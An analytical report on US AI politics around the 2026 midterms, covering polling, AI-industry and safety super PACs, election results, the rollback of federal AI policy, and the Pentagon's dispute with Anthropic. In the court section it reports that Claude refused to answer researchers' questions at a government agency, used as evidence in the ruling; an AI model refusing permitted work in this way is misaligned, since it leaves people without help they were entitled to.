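Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI by the autumn of 2026. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party was better on AI, and roughly three in ten trusted neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most adults (67 per cent) disapproved of how Trump had handled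 AI.

The wording of the question greatly affects the results. In an April poll by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent of registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Only 3 per cent gave any other answer, so the question probably pressed people to choose. Among Republicans, 84 per cent chose their own party, far more than in the AP-NORC poll. Many of them may have been expressing general loyalty rather than a view about AI.

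Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, however, found that Democrats had a significant advantage among voters. It was published two days before the AP-NORC interviews began, and opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week. The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions and Rasmussen surveyed voters instead of all adults, so Democrats may have had a lead among people who were ready to pick a side.

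### Why politicians are more divided than voters

Part of the difference arises because Mathur classified members' general attitudes to AI, while most of the polls in the table asked about regulation. Nearly 60 per cent of the Democrats she classified were critical of AI, compared with under 15 per cent of the Republicans, a gap of about 45 points. Among voters, the gap over whether AI is bad for society was 16 points. Politicians are therefore still much further apart than voters, though perhaps less so on whether there should be any rules, since no Republican Mathur spoke to opposed all rules.

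Voters can also tell a pollster that the government should do more without deciding which agency tests a model, whether federal law overrides state law, or how much delay is acceptable if China is catching up, but legislators have to decide these things. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, described AI to Mathur as "a China issue", and the parties' voters disagree on the China part of the question too.

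People who support "more regulation" may also disagree about who should regulate. A Republican who supports it in 2026 may be imagining officials appointed by Trump, and could object to the same powers under a Democrat. Many Democrats want stricter rules but do not trust the Trump administration to apply them. A bill has to name an agency, so legislators must confront this disagreement before most voters do.

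When an issue has low salience, politicians can safely ignore what voters say they want. Suppose 61 of a senator's 100 Republican voters want a testing rule, but only three would abandon him over it. By opposing the rule he loses three votes at most, and he may avoid a dispute with party leaders or donors who could do him more harm. If the number who would abandon him rose to 15, he would have a strong reason to reconsider, even if support for the rule stayed at 61.

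The gap between voters and politicians could therefore shrink if politicians move towards voters because AI starts to decide elections, or if voters follow their leaders because safety rules become a regular subject of party conflict. Views of AI itself have already proved easy to change, since the party that was more worried in 2023 was the less worried of the two by 2026. Republican support for regulation has been steadier, but the evidence is only about a year of polls that are hard to compare.

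Data centres show how uncertain agreement between the parties can be. Penta Group treated the parties as close on the issue, citing a Heatmap News poll in which 66 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans supported a national moratorium. In a Georgia poll that October, less than a month before the election, 79 per cent of Democrats but 47 per cent of Republicans opposed building more data centres. The two polls used different questions and populations, so the results do not prove that Republicans changed their minds. In the Georgia poll, 61 per cent of Republicans also wanted more regulation of AI.

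## How election money tied AI policy to the parties

A senator who would lose only three votes in a hundred by opposing an AI rule can ignore the voters who want it, but he may find it harder to ignore someone ready to spend millions of dollars to defeat him. In August 2025, AI investors and executives began building a fund to support politicians who favoured light regulation and oppose those who did not. Within months, safety advocates had a rival fund. Both sides gave to Republicans and Democrats, but by November 2026 Democrats were winning elections while attacking Republicans for being close to the AI industry.

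### How a single-issue super PAC is meant to work

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, but it can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Many of the largest super PACs exist to help one party or one candidate. A single-issue super PAC tries to change how politicians of both parties act on one issue, so it can succeed even if control of Congress doesn't change.

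The group raises far more than it could spend in any one race and makes the total public. It then picks an opponent other politicians have heard of and spends heavily to defeat him, while running ads supporting candidates in both parties who agree with it or might come to. A legislator considering sponsoring a bill sees this and may decide that the bill is not worth the trouble, in which case the group has stopped it without spending anything on that legislator.

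Election spending usually has the most effect per dollar in a primary, where a party's voters choose their candidate. The candidates share a party label and many voters know little about them, so advertising has more influence. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary also decides who goes to Congress. The advertisements need not mention the issue the donors care about, and if voters pay little attention to that issue, the advertisements will probably work better without it.

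The AI groups are modeled on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. The next year Congress passed, with votes from both parties, a law the industry wanted on digital currencies tied to the dollar. Congress might have passed it anyway, but AI donors had some reason to think the method worked. Fairshake spent another $166 million in the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Brown ran again that year and won.

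### The rival networks

Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in backing. It supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

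The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. Josh Vlasto, the former Schumer aide and former Fairshake spokesman, runs the network with Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

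Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First later in 2025 to counter Leading the Future. It supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. It has a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by autumn 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

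Anthropic gave its $40 million on condition that Public First not spend it on elections, but the money can still pay for work such as public education. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because using Anthropic's money for that work lets Public First save more of its other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave the super PAC network $1 million. People with a financial stake in AI therefore fund both sides.

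Neither network belongs to a party, but Leading the Future's main donors have split their other political giving much less evenly. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Andreessen and Horowitz's political giving over the election cycle at $116 million and the Brockmans' at $50 million, both mainly for Republicans. The network's only named Democratic funder, the investor Ron Conway, said in October 2026 that he would not give again. A Democrat who accepted the network's help could therefore expect questions about its donors.

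Other groups tried to make the industry's money a campaign issue, which mainly helped Democrats who refused it. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 to oppose groups such as Leading the Future. It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California whom Leading the Future had endorsed. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

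Tomorrow Together backs candidates who support regulating AI and data centres. It won all six races in which it spent money, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. After the election its founder, Shaunna Thomas, called siding with the technology industry a catastrophe and said that the Trump administration and Republicans had done so. Tomorrow Together's approach fits the left populists' hope that Democrats will become the party that stands up to the industry.

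### Alex Bores's primary

Alex Bores was an obvious first target for Leading the Future. As a New York state legislator, he had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. In October 2025 he announced a run for the House in Manhattan. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind a similar law, announced his campaign in the same week. Both were running for safe Democratic seats, where their serious rivals would be other Democrats.

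In November Leading the Future named Bores as the first candidate it would try to defeat, and it spent more than $8.1 million against him through Think Big. Some of the ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software the immigration authorities use. This was a good way to hurt him among Manhattan Democrats, although the network had itself taken money from Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders. Public First spent more in Bores's defence, about $15 million by Stan's account.

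Bores came second in the primary on June 23, 2026, losing to Micah Lasher, another state legislator who had campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, Lasher also supported a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, the main drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, was about to join OpenAI at the time. He suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, according to an article on the website of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules. In its statement on election night, the network praised "strong and smart guardrails" and did not name Bores.

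The effect of the money is unclear. Outside AI money supporting Bores was almost twice the amount opposing him, and he still lost. Nathan Calvin, Encode AI's general counsel, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. If that is right, the attack may have made him better known and brought him supporters. But Encode AI opposes Leading the Future, and candidates often rise from low early poll numbers once a campaign begins.

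Other legislators could have drawn different lessons from the race. Someone who writes a state AI law may face $8 million of hostile advertising, but he may also get more than that in support, and a candidate with similar views can win the same seat. Several people on Leading the Future's side of the industry seem to have decided the attack was a mistake. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, as NDTV Profit reported. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

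### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for AI election spending in 2026 range from about $51 million to more than $117 million. They differ mostly because they include different things.

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge, late October | $50.7 million | Both networks' spending in primaries |
| Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White | $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle |
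| NDTV Profit, after the election | More than $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future, and over $63 million by Public First on its own count |

By late October the networks had also spent about $8.5 million on general elections, bringing Sledge's figure to roughly $59 million. The $79 million figure also covers the last days of the campaign and probably includes smaller groups such as Guardrails Alliance.

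The largest total appears to include spending that a count of House and Senate races would miss, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. A count of Public First's own advertising would leave out the $3 million the group gave to another committee that supported Wiener.

It is also easy to count the same money twice. Leading the Future moved $10 million to each of its party arms in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Adding that $20 million to what the arms later spent on candidates would overstate the network's spending.

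Which side spent more depends on what is counted. By late October, Leading the Future had spent about $35 million directly on candidates, compared with Public First's $24 million. Public First was ahead in the broader totals after the election, but its figure came from the group itself.

In the last weeks of a campaign, super PACs must report spending on candidates within a day, so the early November totals for that spending should be nearly complete. Their full post-election reports, due on December 3, also cover transfers, salaries and late donations, and could change the broader totals.

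### The November results

NDTV Profit found that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time, including the Senate race in Mississippi. The Democrats' later total of 56 senators implies that Leading the Future's candidate there, Cindy Hyde-Smith, lost.

But the network had mostly supported candidates who were going to win anyway. It spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

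Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it put $4.8 million behind Republican Senator Darline Graham. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Both lost to Democrats.

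Most of the Democrats Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. Wiener will enter the House with Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, who won a swing seat. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, had already won a close primary in North Carolina with the network's help. The Republicans who won with its backing include Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

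A candidate's victory doesn't guarantee donors the policies they wanted. Leading the Future paid for advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, said he wanted federal guardrails.

Voters also decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and went against the data centres in 40 of 41 by Stan's count. NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and *The Washington Post* found at least 38 places that did, according to IBTimes UK's *Silicon Valley's Trump Gamble Explodes in Its Face*. The counts probably differ because reporters made them at different times and included different kinds of vote. By any of these counts, the industry lost almost everywhere. However, a town is more likely to hold such a vote if residents have already organised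 against a data centre, and a senator cannot learn from these votes what people think about testing models.

### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent said "crucial" and 33 per cent said "major", but they describe the question as being about data centres. Seventy-six per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

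Voters could name several major factors, so the 56 per cent figure does not measure how many people's votes depended on AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks acknowledge that more voters named government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The figure also does not separate worries about data centres from worries about AI itself.

CBS News reported a similar share, but this may not be independent confirmation because the two networks may have used the same interviews. The firm SSRS polled voters for several news organisations at once, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026).

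CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centres may have helped Democrats win over some independents or persuaded some of their own supporters to vote, but it did not make most Republicans change sides.

### The money and the Democratic wave

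Democrats won Senate seats from Republicans in at least seven states, including Texas and Kansas (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). In an election like that, most Republicans in close races lose, whoever pays for their ads. Republicans backed by Public First lost that year, and so did Republicans backed by Leading the Future, although the two networks wanted opposite policies, so the party label explains those defeats better than AI money does.

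In South Carolina, Graham might have lost by about as much without the network's help. The state seems the likeliest exception because it is so Republican and Andrews campaigned so heavily on data centres. But Republicans also lost other states that they normally win, and in several of those no AI network spent a comparable amount. Elon Musk spent about $224 million in Texas, far more than either AI network spent in any state, and Republicans lost nearly all the statewide races there.

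A better test would compare candidates the networks supported with similar candidates they did not support, in districts with similar voting histories. The Republicans backed by Leading the Future should have lost fewer votes than other Republicans if its money helped them, and more if association with the group hurt them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

Primaries avoid part of the problem, since a wave against one party cannot decide a contest within the other. In the summer of 2026 CNBC reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, as had all of Public First's candidates except Bores. But both networks backed candidates who were already likely to win. Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma already had Trump's endorsement and led their races when Leading the Future announced its support for them, according to Fox News'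 *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*.

Public First also spent about $808,000 on Hern, compared with Leading the Future's $473,000. Both networks can therefore count him as a success, although they disagree about whether states should regulate AI. Spending on a likely winner makes more sense as a way to gain access to him later than to change the result. That access may be worth more to Leading the Future, because stopping a bill in Congress is easier than passing one.

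Election results would not show whether AI money led some legislators not to write a bill. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, a former Biden adviser, argued after the election that members of Congress would now fear voters more than AI money. That seems plausible for a member who has just watched Graham lose, but less obvious for one in a safe seat whose main worry is a primary.

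### Whether money for both parties kept the issue open

Some of the spending cut across party lines. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Public First also advertised for Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had helped defeat the moratorium. Because Public First worked with both parties, Republicans who favoured safety rules had a source of money too.

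Many of the Republicans the network had supported then lost their elections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network backs eight Democrats and eight Republicans who all want testing rules, and that seven of the Democrats and three of the Republicans win in a wave election. The network divided its support evenly, but 70 per cent of its allies in Congress are now Democrats. Even if none of the Republicans lost because of testing rules, fewer of them remain to sponsor the next bill.

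The campaign also publicly tied AI more closely to the Republican Party. Democrats in South Carolina, Ohio and Texas ran against data centres and large technology companies, and Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, spoke of human extinction in his victory speech. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, summed up the result as "the techlash is blue". Some Republicans had tried to change position. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had courted data centres and then announced a halt to new permits, but his opponent criticised the halt as existing in name only and beat him.

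If voters come to see AI as a Democratic issue, a testing rule may look Democratic even when a Republican proposes it, which would make agreement harder. The association is still weak, because the campaign was mostly about electricity, jobs and the power of rich companies. A Republican could vote to test frontier models without accepting what Democrats said about data centres.

Some Republicans took the defeat as a reason to move away from the industry. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology companies, told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China had not worked where the party most needed it. Carson, of Public First, expects voters to demand that both parties' candidates be critical of technology in 2028, though his group depends on people believing this. Other Republicans may lose some trust in groups calling for AI rules because those groups celebrated the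 party's defeat.

Money for both parties probably kept a few Republicans in the debate who would otherwise have had little support, but it did not stop the issue from moving towards the Democrats. The wave caused much of that shift, and Democratic candidates' choice of target and the industry donors' much larger gifts to Republicans contributed to it. Leading the Future intends to spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose the candidates the AI industry backs.

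## How safety policy is undone when power changes hands

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 did not cancel any of Trump's AI policies. His administration had made most of them without a vote in Congress, as the law firm Jones Walker noted in *AI After The Midterms* (2026). Trump can also veto any bill to remove them. Biden's main AI order was easier to undo, because Trump could revoke it himself once he took office.

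Opponents of a policy can revoke an order or repeal a statute, which are public acts with a date. They can also leave the policy formally in place and cut its funding, give the responsible agency a different task, or stop enforcing it. In August 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission's two members adopted a statement that the agency would no longer pursue cases based on disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a practice that treats everyone the same on paper. That ended a possible line of cases against biased AI systems without a vote in Congress. Federal preemption can also make a state rule unenforceable even if the state never repeals it.

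Cutting a programme's funding is often easier than repealing the law that authorises it. Most agencies need new money from Congress every year, so opponents can weaken a programme just by refusing to pass a spending bill that fully funds it.

### What it takes to undo each kind of rule

| Kind of rule | What it takes to undo it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | A company stops complying, or officials stop asking it to | White House accord, September 2026 |
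| Executive order | The president's signature | Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 |
| Agency rule | Usually a new draft, public comments and reasons that satisfy a court | Commerce Department rule on Chinese developers' use of chips abroad, November 2026 |
| Statute | Both chambers, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature or a veto override | Take It Down Act, 2025 |

Agency rules have some protection because an agency must give reasons for withdrawing them. In 1981 the Reagan administration withdrew a rule that would have required air bags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, that the agency had not adequately explained the withdrawal.

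A new agency rule is much easier to remove than an older one. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, with no filibuster, if the president signs. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress authorizes it by law. An administration that finishes an AI rule just before losing power could therefore leave its side worse off than if it had never issued the rule.

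### What was left of Biden's order

In Executive Order 14110, Biden required developers of the largest models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. He did this under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any developer had used at the time.

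In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. His revocation ended the duty to report. If the department had issued a final rule, Trump's officials would have had to withdraw it separately.

Policies with a legal basis outside Biden's order lasted longer. Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology in a 2020 law to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the institute published it before Biden signed his order. A 2022 law requires federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Trump's budget office rewrote Biden's instructions on those uses in April 2025, but it kept the position of chief AI officer at each agency and still required tests and impact assessments for uses that could seriously affect people.

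The order's effects on government agencies outlasted its demands on companies. The reporting duty, the part aimed most directly at catastrophic risks, disappeared completely. Early access to models under Trump's June 2026 order could provide some of the same information, but only from companies that agree to give access.

### The safety institute and its three names

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its staff were to test advanced models and publish guidance on measuring their risks. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let them test new models before and after release. Revoking Biden's order did not automatically close the institute, but Trump's officials could have closed it because Congress had never passed a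 law to establish it.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre was to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign AI systems, and help protect American companies from foreign regulation. Its staff continued to test frontier models, so its most safety-relevant work changed less than one might expect from the new name.

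By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and had lost two directors. The first was fired within days of his hiring in April, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of the parent institute then served as acting director.

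The centre also stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

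A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might soften the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring it more influence and money. Neither report describes the White House changing a finding, but outsiders would struggle to notice such a change while the centre publishes nothing.

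### The June order and the September accord

A future president could revoke Trump's June 2026 order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's. The effect would be smaller, because the order lets developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. They could keep sharing models after a revocation if they found the tests useful, or stop while the order was still in force.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

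The next president will not need to revoke the accord, because it does not bind a company that stops following it. Companies might still keep their auditors, for example to reassure customers or insurers. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. That person could publicize a company's broken promises but could not fine the company.

### Federal action against state laws

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department on January 9, 2026, under Executive Order 14365, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). The task force is separate from the department's newer unit on AI misuse, which works with Clayton.

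CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force's lawyers could sue by arguing that existing federal rules override a state law, that the law unconstitutionally regulates trade between states, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome laws and refer them to the task force.

A referral does not change what a company must do. The government has to sue and persuade a judge, and no federal AI statute bars states from regulating. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation, where Congress expressly barred states from controlling fares and routes. Phil Weiser, Colorado's Democratic attorney general, told MS NOW for *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI* that without action by Congress the president had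 "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws. That goes too far if he meant the government can't sue at all, since judges have allowed it to join at least one such case.

In that case, xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to block a Colorado law that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI argued that the law would force it to retrain its Grok model to express the state's idea of fairness. The Justice Department joined the lawsuit two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. The department said that the law itself encouraged discrimination by race and sex, partly because it made an exception for AI used to increase diversity.

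By July Colorado had repealed and replaced the law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal still singled out the old law. The lawsuit may have hurried the repeal, but Colorado's Democrats, who had passed the law and were still in power, had their own doubts. Governor Jared Polis had expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed its start date.

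In August the Justice Department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither state's law dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models, so the cases are a poor guide to how California's or New York's frontier rules would fare in court.

Democrats may now try to cut off the task force's funding. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in December 2025 to stop agencies from spending federal funds to carry out Trump's order, and Jones Walker lists litigation against state AI laws among the things the next Congress could refuse to fund. Trump could veto a spending bill that withheld the money, but he would risk leaving other parts of the government unfunded.

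The outgoing Republican Congress also has a last chance to override state laws. Government funding expires on December 11, 2026, and Republicans could add a preemption clause to the spending bill. They tried this with the defence bill a year earlier but dropped the clause after objections from both parties.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over safety limits that no law required. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred military users from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects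 and attacks targets without human involvement.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

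Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. He formalized the designation on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the contract.

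#### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges to his use of them went to different courts. One law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, a Biden appointee, suspended the government's actions under that law on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27.

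Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the same limits were in force, and nobody there had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the company gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it.

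The appeals court in Washington considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend Hegseth's decision, and on September 25 it upheld the decision by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, even with good intentions, would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary.

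According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), part of the evidence for that conclusion was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency. This appears to be the incident Lin had considered unimportant, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The incident mattered more under a law that does not require bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that law also required bad intent.

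The judges in the majority said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law. They agreed with her less on free speech. They held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting its contract terms, not for advocating AI safety, according to the conservative website PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

Legal scholars had already disagreed on this point. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued that refusing to sell a product for some purpose is not speech, even if the seller gives principled reasons. In *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation* (2026), Clay Calvert thought Trump's and Hegseth's posts would help Anthropic's claim.

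On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work, but the government cannot enforce the wider ban.

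#### Whether the partisan label mattered

Anthropic was already known for supporting AI regulation when Trump's Pentagon gave it the agreement in July 2025, so the label does not explain how the dispute started. The two sides then argued about contract terms. The Pentagon might well have moved to another supplier whatever Anthropic's politics were, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so.

The label is more relevant to the severity of the response. The Pentagon could have replaced Claude without the Treasury also dropping it, or military suppliers giving it up for unrelated work. Trump and Hegseth announced those measures in posts that also condemned Anthropic's ideology. Amodei, who was hardly a neutral observer, told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

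Still, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, which is different from punishing a company for being left-wing. A company with Republican ties might have been treated the same way if it had embarrassed Hegseth in the press. There is no such company to compare Anthropic with, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The administration was also discussing cooperation on Anthropic's Mythos model by April, and it included the company in the September accord.

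Anthropic's supporters came from more than one party. The libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union and Dean Ball, who had drafted Trump's AI Action Plan, all took its side. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA under Barack Obama, and a group of Catholic theologians later urged the full court to hear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

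The Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The institute argued that officials answerable to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier who can withhold technology creates a risk whatever its motives. Someone could accept that argument and still want Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons. Those limits would still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers.

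### What happened to older policies

Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), a study of executive orders from 1937 to 2013, found that presidents were more likely to revoke an order if their views were far from those of the president who issued it. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order fits this finding well, although he cancelled many other Biden policies at the same time and may not have considered the order separately.

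In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every domestic programme that the federal government created between 1971 and 2003. They found that changes in the party make-up of Congress strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how much money they received, with programmes at greater risk once that make-up differed more from that of the Congress that created them. A body such as CAISI, which depends on Congress for its money, is therefore at risk from congressional elections as well as presidential ones.

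Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) that Congress was more likely to amend major federal laws passed under divided government, even though both parties had to accept them. A plausible reason is that each party accepts provisions it dislikes and tries to change them later. An amendment can also repair or strengthen a law, so this result does not mean that such laws are more likely to disappear.

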